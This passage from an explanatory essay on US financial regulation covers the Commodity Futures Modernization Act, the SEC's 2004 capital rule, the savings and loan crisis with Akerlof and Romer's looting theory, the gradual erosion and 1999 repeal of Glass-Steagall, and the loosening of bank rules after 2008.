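The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 is a clearer case of refusing to extend regulation. According to Barr, it exempted privately traded derivatives from virtually all oversight by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the SEC. But the commission had already exempted most such contracts in 1993, so the Act removed little existing supervision. It mainly stopped the agencies from adding supervision later, which Brooksley Born had proposed looking into two years before the Act.

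Supporters reasonably argued that these contracts needed legal certainty, because if a court had decided they were illegal futures, firms could have refused to pay on the ones they were losing money on. Congress could have settled that question and still let an agency require capital or collateral, but it did not. The insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities without setting aside enough to pay, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to lend it up to $85 billion. Nobody can say whether an agency with the power to stop this would have used it.

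The most disputed change of the period is the SEC's 2004 capital rule for investment banks. It let the five largest independent firms, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage subsidiaries needed. In return, the parent companies agreed to SEC supervision of the whole group. Kane counts a change as deregulation only if it relaxes one restriction without tightening another, so the 2004 rule does not meet his definition.

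Three of the five brokerages' parent companies were borrowing heavily before the 2004 rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at four of the five and found that these three had leverage of at least 28 to 1 in 1998, higher than in 2006. Critics, including former SEC official Lee Pickard, blamed the rule for removing a debt limit of roughly 12 to 1, after which some of the firms passed 30 to 1. At that level, a fall of little more than 3 percent in the value of a firm's assets wipes out its capital. But the old limit had applied to the brokerage subsidiaries, not their parents, and had left out much of the subsidiaries' secured borrowing. Large brokerages had also been using a different test for decades.

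The stronger criticism is of the supervision the SEC promised in exchange. In 2008, the SEC's inspector general found that staff had seen Bear Stearns's high leverage and its concentration in mortgage securities before the firm collapsed, but had not made it reduce either. Firms could also leave the program whenever they chose, which SEC chairman Christopher Cox called a fundamental flaw when he ended the program in September 2008. By then, none of the five firms was still an independent investment bank.

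## Relaxing rules for firms already failing: the savings and loan crisis

Officials sometimes loosen a rule because the firms under it can no longer comply. By the end of 1982, hundreds of American savings and loans (S&Ls), which took deposits and made home loans, were insolvent. The government closed some, but for most it chose forbearance, which means letting a firm keep operating while it is insolvent or breaking a rule, in the hope that it recovers. It also let these firms grow and make riskier loans. The cleanup cost more than $150 billion.

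### How a safe business lost its capital

S&Ls funded fixed-rate mortgages of up to thirty years with savings that depositors could withdraw at short notice. The Cato Institute explains that this was usually profitable, because long-term interest rates are normally higher than short-term ones and many owners sell their houses and repay their loans early. In the 1970s, inflation pushed interest rates up. Owners then stayed in their houses longer and more buyers took over the seller's mortgage, so S&Ls were left holding old, low-rate loans for longer just as those loans became a burden.

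Suppose an S&L has $100 of mortgages at a fixed 6 percent, $95 of deposits and $5 of capital. Leaving out its running costs, a year looks like this:

| Rate paid on deposits | Interest received | Interest paid | Result | Capital after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $6.00 | $3.80 | +$2.20 | $7.20 |
| 11% | $6.00 | $10.45 | −$4.45 | $0.55 |

At 11 percent, one year's losses nearly wipe out the capital, even if every borrower pays on time. Selling the mortgages would not help, because an investor who can earn 11 percent elsewhere would pay only about $71 for a $100 loan that pays 6 percent and falls due in ten years. At that price, the S&L owes $24 more than its assets are worth, but its books still value the loan at $100. By 1980, the industry as a whole was insolvent by more than $100 billion, according to *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993).

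The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* counts only 143 S&L failures in the 45 years before 1980, which cost the industry's insurance fund $306 million. From 1980 to 1982, 118 S&Ls failed, at a cost of $3.5 billion. Another 415, with $220 billion of assets, were insolvent but still open at the end of 1982. The industry's capital had fallen from 5.3 percent of assets to 0.5 percent in two years.

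The long calm had also left supervision weak. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated S&Ls, promoted their growth, and controlled their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). Because borrowers rarely defaulted and house prices kept rising, the Board's examiners checked whether an S&L followed the rules and paid less attention to whether it was sound. Until 1987 they could not make an S&L set money aside promptly for likely losses. In 1984 they earned $24,775 on average, while FDIC examiners earned $32,505. The officials who were supposed to act on the examiners' findings worked for regional banks that the S&Ls owned.

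### What officials loosened

A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but FSLIC had reserves of $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem and did not want to alarm people by closing so many firms at once. Many officials also thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Roger Mehle, a Treasury official, argued that S&Ls had no serious problem because they received their income in cash, while most of the interest they owed was just credited to savers' accounts. An S&L could stay open for years this way, but each credit added to its debts.

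The loosening had begun under President Carter and continued under Reagan. The rules called capital "net worth" and measured it against insured deposits.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 1980 | A federal law raises deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, starts to phase out the caps on deposit interest, allows loans for buying and developing land, and lets the Bank Board set the capital requirement between 3 and 6 percent |
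| November 1980 | The Bank Board cuts the requirement from 5 to 4 percent |
| September 1981 | S&Ls may spread losses on the loans they sell over ten years |
| January 1982 | The Bank Board cuts the requirement to 3 percent |
| April 1982 | One person may own an entire S&L, where the rules had required at least 400 shareholders |
| July 1982 | S&Ls may write off "goodwill" over as long as 40 years, up from 10 |
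| October 1982 | A second law, the Garn–St Germain Act, widens S&Ls' investment powers and ends the limit on the size of a loan relative to the property's value |

The true requirement was often far below 3 percent. New S&Ls had twenty years to reach the full amount, so in its first year a new S&L needed only a twentieth of it, or 0.15 percent. At that rate, $2 million of capital could support $1.3 billion of assets, 650 times as much. A fast-growing S&L could also lower its requirement by basing it on its average deposits over five years, which were much smaller than its current deposits.

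The goodwill rule let S&Ls that took over failing ones count the losses as capital. In an FDIC example, a healthy S&L takes over a failing one with $100,000 of deposits and a $100,000 mortgage now worth $80,000. The buyer records the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. As the borrower repays the mortgage in full over about ten years, the buyer books the $20,000 discount as income, or $2,000 a year. If it writes off the goodwill over 40 years, the annual expense is only $500. The takeover therefore adds $1,500 a year to reported profit for a decade, before counting the high interest on the deposits. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's official capital.

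Such accounting also constrained the Bank Board, which could not act until an S&L was insolvent under the board's own lenient rules. At the end of 1984, 71 S&Ls were insolvent by that measure. With goodwill and similar items excluded, the number was 695.

States loosened their rules too, partly because they lost fees when S&Ls switched to federal charters. Measured by assets, California lost more than half of its state-chartered industry between 1980 and 1982. From January 1983, it let the remaining S&Ls invest in real estate without limit. The state's supervisory staff had shrunk from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983. FSLIC insured most state-chartered S&Ls, so a state could attract business with lax rules and leave most of the losses to the federal fund.

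### Why an insolvent firm gambles

Suppose an S&L owes $10 more than its assets are worth. If the government closes it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays $10. If it stays open, the owners can make a bet that has a 30% chance of winning $20 and a 70% chance of losing $20, for an average loss of $8.

| | Close today | Bet wins (30%) | Bet loses (70%) | Average with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
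| Owners receive | $0 | $10 | $0 | $3 |
| Insurer pays | $10 | $0 | $30 | $21 |

The bet raises the owners' expected payoff from $0 to $3 and the insurer's expected loss from $10 to $21. Of the insurer's additional $11 loss, $3 goes to the owners and $8 goes to no one. Capital discourages such bets even when no examiner is watching. Owners of a sound S&L with $20 of capital would refuse this one, because it would leave them with $12 on average.

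If a firm is insolvent by *D* and a bet wins *G* with probability *p*, its owners' expected gain is *p*(*G* − *D*). This is positive whenever *G* is larger than *D*, however small *p* is. If the firm is insolvent by $25, a $20 win leaves its owners with nothing, so they need a bigger bet. The deeper the insolvency, the more reason owners have to grow the firm, and insured deposits let them do so. An S&L could draw savings from across the country through brokers by paying slightly more interest than its rivals.

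Between 1982 and 1985 the S&L industry's assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as those of banks. The assets of Texas S&Ls grew by 117 percent. S&Ls bought stakes in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks that loans to property developers caused most of the damage. Insolvent Texas S&Ls also bid so hard for deposits that even well-capitalized banks in the state had to pay about half a percentage point more than banks elsewhere.

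Interest rates fell, as supporters of forbearance had hoped, and the industry as a whole made a profit in 1983. But the number of insolvent S&Ls rose from 415 at the end of 1982 to 705 at the end of 1985. Lower rates helped S&Ls that still held ordinary mortgages, but others had replaced the risk of rising rates with the risk that developers would default.

### Akerlof and Romer's theory of looting

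Akerlof and Romer argue that many S&L owners expected their firms to fail and took out as much money as they could before that happened. Gambling doesn't explain everything owners did, because someone who bets on a loan wants the borrower to repay it, and some S&Ls did not even have borrowers fill out an application.

Let *V* be what the firm is worth if its owner runs it honestly, and *M* the most the owner can take out before it fails. Honest management pays better unless *M* is larger than *V*, in which case the owner takes *M* and leaves the debts to the insurer. The owner then has no interest in whether the firm's loans are good, because the insurer will bear the losses.

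Suppose the firm's value, *V*, is $5. The owner makes $100 of loans that will lose $30 but show high profits at first, which lets him pay himself $8. He ends up $3 better off than if he had run the firm honestly. The firm is now worth 5 − 30 − 8, or −$33, and the insurer must cover the $33. The owner destroys $30 to gain $3, which is why Akerlof and Romer compare this behavior to looting in a riot.

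Their full model has three dates. At the first, the owners put in capital, take deposits and choose assets. At the second, they pay themselves up to a limit that depends on accounting rules. At the third, the assets pay off, and the owners either receive what is left or default. The model has no uncertainty, so nobody in it is gambling, yet owners still bankrupt solvent firms whenever the limit exceeds the firm's value. Akerlof and Romer then add fraud, which raises the amount owners can take but brings a risk of prosecution. Owners loot if

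*M*(*A*, *F*) − *C*(*F*) > *V*

for some choice of assets *A* and fraud *F*, where *C* is the expected cost of getting caught.

Several changes in 1980–1982 raised *M* or lowered *V*. Goodwill and lower capital requirements let owners take more out, and the end of the interest caps made an honest S&L less valuable. Sole ownership let one person both control the firm and collect the money. Development loans were especially useful for inflating profits. In the FDIC's example, a developer wants to borrow $1 million for two years, at 12 percent interest and with a $40,000 fee. The S&L lends $1.28 million and takes the interest and fee out of the loan. It reports $280,000 of income over two years, although the developer has paid nothing. A 3 percent capital requirement on the whole loan would be only $38,400.

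An S&L needed high appraisals to justify such loans. Around Empire Savings, near Dallas, owners and developers sold land back and forth at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser cited those prices as evidence of the land's value. Empire grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984.

It is uncertain how much of the total loss came from looting. Akerlof and Romer put the full cost of cleaning up failed S&Ls where investigators suspected fraud at about $54 billion, which is far more than the owners could have taken. They also cite Benjamin Esty's finding that 26.8 percent of S&Ls with shareholders failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutual S&Ls, which belonged to their depositors. Shareholders could profit from looting much more easily than depositors could, but they could also profit more from gambling.

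Two economists who discussed the paper when it came out were not fully convinced. Robert Hall said the paper proves the loans were terrible but shows little of what owners got out of them, so some owners may have been incompetent rather than dishonest. Gregory Mankiw argued that an owner who gambles will also loot in case the gamble fails. He added that if the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving, people might have come to admire the Texas lenders for their foresight. These objections make it hard to say how many owners were looters, but they do little to defend the rules, which rewarded both gambling and looting.

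### The Keating affair and the law of 1989

The Bank Board began to tighten the rules after Empire failed. It limited how fast S&Ls could grow, and in January 1985 it restricted their direct investments, such as property they owned themselves, to 10 percent of assets unless they got permission for more. The industry's growth fell from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to under 10 percent in 1985. S&L owners, the administration and powerful members of Congress fought the new rules, and some called the regulators "Gestapo-like".

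The best-known fight concerned Charles Keating, whose property company had bought Lincoln Savings in California in 1984. Examiners in San Francisco found that Lincoln had exceeded the investment limit by more than $600 million. In April 1987, five senators met regulators to discuss the case. Keating had raised about $1.3 million for their campaigns and related causes. The San Francisco office recommended seizing Lincoln, but the Bank Board removed the office from the case, and the government did not seize the firm until April 1989. Meanwhile, thousands of customers bought uninsured bonds from Lincoln's parent company and lost their money when it went bankrupt. Cleaning up Lincoln cost $2.8 billion, according to Akerlof and Romer.

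The senators' pressure was clearly political interference, but it explains only a small part of the delay. In 1987, 672 insolvent S&Ls were still open, most of them without powerful political allies. FSLIC had become insolvent in 1986 and could not afford to close them. The industry fought plans to refill the fund, and in 1987 Congress let it borrow $10.8 billion, far less than it needed. The candidates hardly mentioned the problem in the 1988 presidential campaign. In March 1989, Blum (1989), speaking for the Congressional Budget Office, told senators that about 350 S&Ls were insolvent and that another 150 or so would probably become insolvent within about a year.

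In August 1989, Congress abolished both the Bank Board and FSLIC and committed taxpayers' money to the cleanup for the first time. Congress also created the Resolution Trust Corporation, which closed 747 S&Ls by 1995. The law tightened capital requirements and phased out the use of goodwill as capital. Healthy S&Ls had taken over failing ones on the understanding that goodwill would count, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking that promise.

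### What the crisis cost

Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 savings and loans with a total of $519 billion in assets failed, according to Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*. In *Resolution Trust Corporation's 1995 and 1994 Financial Statements* (1996), the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) estimated the total cost at $160.1 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132.1 billion. Using later figures, Curry and Shibut lowered the total to $152.9 billion and the taxpayers' share to $123.8 billion, with the industry paying the rest.

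Some published estimates of the crisis's cost reached $500 billion. Curry and Shibut explain that the highest figures include decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. That counts the same cost twice, like saying a $100,000 house cost $300,000 because of the mortgage interest.

The gap between the $25 billion estimate for early 1983 and the final bill overstates the cost of waiting, because a dollar in 1983 was worth more than a dollar ten years later. Akerlof and Romer make a fairer comparison. If every S&L had lost as much per dollar of assets as the mutual ones did, the cleanup would have cost $26.8 billion in 1982, or just under $60 billion by 1993 with interest. The actual cost on the same basis was $140 billion. By this estimate, more than half the cost came from what happened after the industry's first collapse. Economic Commentary (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank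 of Cleveland, likewise concluded that forbearance was "a losing proposition for taxpayers".

Looser rules caused only part of the additional loss. A 1981 tax law encouraged commercial building until Congress withdrew the benefit in 1986, the same year oil prices collapsed. Barr notes that more than 1,600 banks also failed between 1980 and 1994 despite stronger supervision, though cleaning up those failures cost only $36 billion.

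### Complacency and distress

The crisis partly fits the claim that calm weakens regulation. After 45 years with few failures, the industry still depended on interest rates staying low, and its regulator had too few examiners with too little power. These weaknesses were mostly the result of neglect, which the long calm explains well.

Complacency explains the changes of 1980–1982 less well. S&Ls were already in deep trouble when the Bank Board cut the capital requirements. Officials loosened the rules because the industry could not meet them and they did not want to pay for closing it. As Kregel argued about deregulation more generally, they were trying to restore the firms' profits. Barr describes deregulation during a boom, followed by further loosening as the industry's weaknesses became clear. The order seems to have been nearly the reverse, since the expansion Barr has in mind began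 in 1982, when most of the federal loosening was over.

There was some complacency even then. Since the early 1970s, reformers had recommended wider powers for S&Ls together with stronger supervision and changes to deposit insurance. Congress granted the powers without the safeguards, and the administration encouraged agencies to cut their examination staff. People who had never seen an S&L lose much money on its loans may have found it easy to believe that examiners didn't matter much.

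Mutual savings banks had been through the same quiet decades as the S&Ls and held similar mortgages when interest rates rose. The FDIC insured them and had enough money to close the worst cases. It allowed some forbearance, but it restricted the banks' growth and made less use of lenient accounting. From 1981 to 1986 it spent about $7 billion on them. Because the savings banks had a quarter of the S&Ls' assets, Akerlof and Romer calculate that the same approach would have resolved the S&L crisis for about $28 billion. The savings banks may have had better managers or stronger local economies, but the comparison suggests that forbearance is much less costly when an insurer can afford to close the worst firms and restricts the growth of the others.

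## Reinterpretation, then repeal: the Glass-Steagall Act

Congress ended the separation of commercial and investment banking in 1999, 66 years after creating it, but much of the separation had already gone by then. Officials had loosened the savings and loan rules in about two years while trying to keep an insolvent industry operating, whereas the Glass-Steagall Act weakened over decades, mostly because agencies and courts kept widening the meaning of a few words in it.

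### The gap in section 20

The separation rested on four sections of the Banking Act of 1933:

| Section | What it forbade | Since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | National banks underwriting or dealing in most securities | In force |
| 20 | Banks in the Federal Reserve System affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in the securities business | Repealed |
| 21 | Securities firms taking deposits | In force |
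| 32 | Banks and securities firms sharing officers or directors | Repealed |

Underwriting securities means buying them from the company or government that issues them and reselling them to investors. A dealer buys and sells existing securities with its own money. Section 16 exempted a list of "bank-eligible" securities, mainly government bonds.

The gap concerned affiliates, which are companies with the same owner as a bank. Outside the listed exceptions, a bank could not do any underwriting itself. But section 20 only barred it from affiliating with a firm "engaged principally" in underwriting, so an affiliate could legally do some. Nobody tested how much for half a century. When three large banking groups applied to underwrite through affiliates, the Federal Reserve (1987) described this part of the law as "dormant provisions".

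The answer depended on the meaning of two words in section 20, "principally" and "securities". The banks argued that "principally" referred to a firm's largest activity, so an affiliate could earn up to half its revenue from underwriting. Trade associations for investment banks and mutual funds argued that the word covered any substantial or regular activity. If government bonds did not count as "securities", a firm whose entire business was underwriting and trading could still comply, as long as most of that business was in government bonds.

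### From 5 percent to 25 percent

The courts had already given agencies room to settle such questions. In *Investment Company Institute v. Camp* (1971), the Supreme Court stopped national banks from offering what were in effect mutual funds. It reasoned that a bank with its own fund might make unwise loans to support the fund or give customers bad advice. But the Court held that judges should give "great weight" to an agency's reasonable reading of the law, and that the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, had not offered one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*, agencies responded by writing detailed legal justifications for their approvals, most of which courts upheld.

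The three banking groups wanted to use affiliates that already traded government bonds. Proxmire (1987), who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker that the Fed had no authority to approve the applications. The Fed's governors approved most of the groups' requests in April 1987, by three votes to two. They took the stricter view of "principally" but decided that government bonds did not count as securities under section 20. An affiliate could earn up to 5 percent of its revenue from ineligible securities and have up to 5 percent of the market in any one type. At first the ineligible types allowed were commercial paper, mortgage securities and municipal revenue bonds, which a local government repays from a project's income.

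Volcker and Governor Wayne Angell voted against the order. They thought banks should have these powers but believed the law did not allow it, because the affiliates would be "wholly engaged" in securities. They warned that the majority's reading would legally allow banks to join with some of the country's main investment banks, and they asked Congress to change the law instead.

A limit set as a share of revenue has a weakness, because an affiliate can earn more from ineligible business by adding eligible business. If it earns *E* from eligible business and the limit is *L*, it can earn up to *E* × *L* / (1 − *L*) from ineligible business. For an affiliate with $900 million of eligible revenue, the limits would have worked out as follows:

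| Year of decision | Limit | Most it could earn from ineligible securities |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $47 million |
| 1989 | 10% | $100 million |
| 1996 | 25% | $300 million |

The Federal Reserve knew that banking groups had moved government bond business out of their banks and into these affiliates, which raised *E*. It answered that the market-share limit would apply however large an affiliate became. In February 1988 the Second Circuit removed that limit in *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System*, holding that Congress had been worried about banks' solvency, not their market share. The court upheld the rest of the order. It found that the Federal Reserve had failed to address its own 1936 reading of section 32, which implied that government bonds were securities, but deferred to the agency because it considered the wording of section 20 ambiguous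 and the new reading reasonable.

Congress had imposed a moratorium on such approvals, but it expired in March 1988. That month the Senate voted 94 to 2 for a bill, sponsored by Proxmire himself, to repeal much of the separation. The House never passed it. In 1989 the Federal Reserve allowed five banking groups to underwrite all kinds of corporate bonds and shares, and raised the revenue limit to 10 percent.

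The Federal Reserve raised the limit to 25 percent in December 1996, when 41 affiliates had some of these powers. Its *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) justifies the increase partly by changes in fees. Suppose an affiliate earns $8 million from ineligible securities and $92 million from everything else. It then switches its ineligible business to shares and riskier bonds, which pay three times the fees, so that revenue rises to $24 million. Meanwhile, falling brokerage commissions cut its other revenue to $72 million. Its ineligible share rises from 8 percent to 25 percent, although it does no more business than before.

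This is a reasonable argument, though the Federal Reserve conceded that higher fees partly compensate for higher risk. The Fed also relied on its nine years of experience supervising the affiliates, which is weaker evidence because even a dangerous business can go nine years without serious trouble. The affiliates had built this record under limits of 5 and 10 percent, so it showed little about what would happen under a limit of 25 percent.

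Of the 42 public comments on the increase, 34 supported it. The Securities Industry Association, which represented investment banks, objected that banks would have little reason to support a broader reform law once regulators had given them so much of what they wanted. The Comptroller was also loosening limits on banks. In 1995 the Supreme Court had held that he could authorize activities beyond those listed in the banking statute. American Banker's *It Was a Most Remarkable Year* reports that in 1996 he set up a procedure for national banks to underwrite securities or sell insurance through their own subsidiaries.

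### New research on the banks of the 1920s

Economists had meanwhile undermined the original case for the Act. In the 1930s, Senate investigators reported that banks' affiliates had speculated and "unloaded" securities on unsuspecting depositors, and many people concluded that the securities business had ruined banks and cheated investors.

Eugene White's *Before the Glass-Steagall Act* (1986) tested the first charge. About 26 percent of all national banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Of the 62 that had securities affiliates in 1929, 4 failed (6.5 percent), as did 11 of the 145 that ran securities operations through their own bond departments (7.6 percent). Part of this gap probably reflects size, since large city banks were more likely to have a securities business and small rural banks were more likely to fail. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that securities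 ruined the banks.

*Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) tested the second charge, that banks had dumped bad securities on the public, by comparing securities that bank affiliates underwrote in the 1920s with similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks. If the charge were true, the affiliates' securities should have done worse, but they did better. Investors seem to have understood the conflict of interest and allowed for it. In 1996 the Federal Reserve cited this study, along with two others that reached similar conclusions, as evidence that the premise of the 1933 law "may have been inaccurate".

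The research suggested that how banks combined the two businesses mattered. In *Organization Structure and Credibility*, Kroszner and Rajan (1995) found that banks got higher prices for the securities they underwrote if they kept underwriting at a distance from lending, and concluded that regulators' interest in "firewalls" between the two may be reasonable. All of this evidence predates federal deposit insurance, which left depositors with little reason to watch their banks. The studies are good evidence against the charge of fraud, but weaker evidence about the danger of combining a risky business with insured deposits.

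Comparisons between countries don't settle the question either. Canada's banks had no such restrictions, yet Canada had less banking trouble than the United States in both the Depression and 2008. Several European countries also allowed banks to combine the two businesses, and some of them had banking crises in the 1990s. In the United States, the effect of the Act's restrictions is hard to separate from that of deposit insurance, because Congress created both in the same law.

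### The Citigroup merger and the vote of 1999

Repeal bills kept stalling in Congress. In 1995 the House Commerce Committee sent one to the full House without a recommendation (*Financial Services Competitiveness Act of 1995*), and it never became law. In the spring of 1998, House leaders postponed a vote on another because they expected to lose. Days later Citicorp, which owned one of the largest American banks, announced a merger with Travelers, an insurance and securities group. Existing law barred a bank's parent company from owning insurers, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Firms Betting on Change of Federal Laws*.

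The main obstacle to the merger was the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, although the merger is often remembered as a breach of Glass-Steagall. The 1956 act gave any company that acquired a bank two years to dispose of forbidden businesses, and the Federal Reserve could add up to three more. According to the Federal Reserve's *Order Approving Formation of a Bank Holding Company* (1998), the forbidden businesses would make up less than 15 percent of the combined company's assets. Travelers also owned Salomon Smith Barney, one of the country's largest investment banks. The new company, Citigroup, could keep it as long as the affiliates met the 25 percent revenue test. Volcker and Angell had warned of this kind of combination eleven years earlier.

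Consumer Reports (1998) published a letter to the Federal Reserve arguing that existing law forbade the merger and asking for a plan showing how Citigroup would sell the insurers. The governors decided that Travelers had given enough detail and approved the merger 5 to 1, according to CBS News' *Citibank-Travelers Merger OK'd*. Citigroup, the world's largest banking company, would have to give up its insurance business by October 2003 at the latest unless Congress changed the law.

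In May 1999 the Senate passed a repeal bill by 54 to 44, largely along party lines. The main dispute was over banks' duty to lend in poor neighborhoods. Once negotiators settled it, most opposition ended, and on November 4 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act passed by 90 to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House. President Clinton signed it eight days later. The law let one company own banks, securities firms and insurers. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that by October 2000 less than 2 percent of Citigroup's assets were still in forbidden businesses.

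In the final debate, members of Congress disagreed about what to conclude from the decades since the Depression. Senator Bob Kerrey called fears of another 1929 "dramatically overblown". Phil Gramm, the new law's main sponsor in the Senate, said at the signing that in the 1930s people had thought government was the answer, and that they had since learned it was not. Senator Byron Dorgan predicted that within ten years Congress would regret having forgotten "the lessons of the past". In the House, John Dingell warned that the new companies would be too big to fail and that taxpayers would have to rescue them.

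Kerrey came closest to treating a long calm as proof that the danger was gone. But supporters of repeal also argued that finance had changed and that American firms needed to compete with foreign ones, and they had research showing that the original rule rested on a doubtful account of history. They did not settle how to supervise the new conglomerates, and Barr faults Congress for not creating oversight to match their risks.

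### Did repeal cause the crisis of 2008?

Most of the firms at the center of the panic could have existed in the same form without repeal. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were stand-alone investment banks, and AIG was an insurer. The losses began with home mortgages, which banks had always been free to make and keep. Section 16, which limited banks' purchases of mortgage securities not guaranteed by the mortgage agencies Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, stayed in force throughout. Many of the loans came from lenders that took no deposits and sold the loans to investment banks, which turned them into securities for pension funds and other investors. The 1933 Act had never forbidden any of this. The Congressional Research Service therefore concludes that the Act's erosion and repeal were probably not the primary cause of the housing boom and bust.

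Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, argues that Glass-Steagall would have made it worse by preventing rescues such as JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns.

Citigroup is the hardest case for this side to explain. It needed $45 billion of government capital and a guarantee on about $300 billion of its assets, and many of its losses came from mortgage securities that its own investment bank had assembled. Dingell's warning about size was accurate in this case. If the investment bank had been a separate company, its losses would have fallen first on its own shareholders and creditors, and the government might have had less reason to step in.

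Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, argued that repeal had let the aggressive culture of securities traders displace the caution of commercial bankers, which led to more risk-taking and higher leverage inside firms with government protection. This is plausible for Citigroup but hard to test. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in 2008 mainly because of its own mortgage loans, so bankers could evidently be reckless without the influence of traders.

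Competition may also have lowered standards. The Congressional Research Service describes a European Central Bank study in which securities underwritten by banks' affiliates defaulted more often than those underwritten by independent investment banks, perhaps because the affiliates, as newcomers, took worse deals to win business. Kroszner and Rajan found the reverse for the 1920s. The European Central Bank study covered about 4,000 corporate bonds from the years before full repeal, so it is evidence about the effects of the Federal Reserve's orders and only indirect evidence about mortgages in the 2000s.

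Barr criticizes the 1999 law for letting investment banks compete with banking groups without being subject to the same rules. This criticism fits the record of Bear Stearns and Lehman better than the other arguments do. But it concerns what Congress left out of the law, which Congress could have fixed by supervising investment banks without restoring the separation.

Much of the disagreement over Glass-Steagall's role in the 2008 crisis comes from whether people compare 2008 with the law as it stood in 1998 or as most people understood it in 1970. Repeal changed little from 1998, when Citigroup already owned Salomon Smith Barney and bank affiliates had been underwriting mortgage securities for a decade. The change from 1970 was large, because no banking group could then have owned a major investment bank. Citigroup would probably have lost less under the older law, but the housing boom,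 the bad mortgages and the run on Lehman could all have happened anyway. The 1999 vote therefore explains very little of the crisis, though the longer erosion of the law probably made it worse at a few very large banks.

### Why the separation wore away

A long calm explains only part of the erosion. The Federal Reserve's first order came in 1987, during the worst run of bank failures since the Depression. One of its concerns was that banks were losing their safest borrowers to the commercial paper market and keeping the riskier ones. This matches Kregel's account, in which officials loosen rules because competitors are taking the banks' business. The 1996 increase fits the explanation of a long calm better, since the Federal Reserve relied on an uneventful record.

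The wording of section 20 made gradual change easy. The phrase "engaged principally" set no numerical limit, so an agency had to choose one and could later change it. Opponents pointed out in 1996 that the Federal Reserve had rejected any limit above 10 percent in 1987. The Fed replied, correctly, that the law let an agency change its position if it explained why. No single step looked like the end of Glass-Steagall, and each gave banks more to lose if Congress reversed course.

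The separation also had few committed defenders. Volcker and Proxmire objected to how the Federal Reserve was changing the rule, but both wanted banks to have more freedom. The most persistent opponents of loosening the rule were investment banks, which the Act protected from competition. By 1996 even their association wanted a broader reform law, and seven of its members wrote separately to disagree with its opposition to the 25 percent limit. Depositors and taxpayers had no comparable organization working to keep the rule.

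Reversing the change has proved much harder than making it. After 2008 Congress restricted banks' trading for their own profit but did not restore sections 20 and 32. McDonald (2016), who argues that repeal did not cause the crisis, notes that both parties' 2016 platforms called for bringing Glass-Steagall back. Congress has still not done so. In the 1980s, regulators could have kept the separation simply by refusing banks' applications, but restoring it now would mean breaking up some of the largest companies in the country.

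## Raising thresholds and lowering requirements: bank rules since 2008

In 2010 Congress passed the broadest set of new bank rules since the 1930s, and eight years later it began to loosen them. After three large banks failed in 2023, regulators proposed to tighten the rules again, but by 2026 they were proposing cuts.

### What Dodd-Frank and Basel III added

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for every banking group with at least $50 billion of assets. These groups faced tougher rules on capital and on liquidity, which means holding cash or assets that can be sold quickly. They had to write "living wills" explaining how to wind them up if they failed. The Fed also began running yearly stress tests, which estimate how much each group would lose in a hypothetical severe recession.

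Basel III, an international agreement on bank standards, dates from the same year, with further parts added in 2017. It limits leverage in two ways. Under the risk-based requirement, each asset is weighted by its risk, so a business loan might count in full, a mortgage at half its value and a US government bond at zero. The bank needs capital equal to a percentage of the total, known as its risk-weighted assets. Under the leverage requirement, it needs capital equal to a percentage of everything it owns, plus some of its promises to lend, regardless of risk. Stephen Cecchetti, Kermit Schoenholtz and Jeremy Kress (2026) explain in *Courting Crisis* that the risk-based measure is more precise than the leverage measure but easier to game.

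The agreement also created a liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. The world's most important banks, including eight American groups, must hold extra capital.

The strictest measure of capital is common equity tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of shareholders' money. For the largest American banks, it rose from low single digits to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that the post-crisis rules had made banks substantially more resilient, but he supported reconsidering some of them.

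### The law of 2018 and the rules of 2019

In May 2018 President Trump signed a law that raised Dodd-Frank's threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The law exempted banking groups with less than $100 billion from those standards. For groups between $100 billion and $250 billion, Congress let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep.

Regional banks had asked for a higher threshold for years. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), told the Senate that the threshold should be raised and that banks like his posed no systemic risk. The bill also exempted small local banks from several rules, which gave members of Congress a more popular reason to support it. The Senate passed it 67 to 31, with 17 votes from the Democratic caucus.

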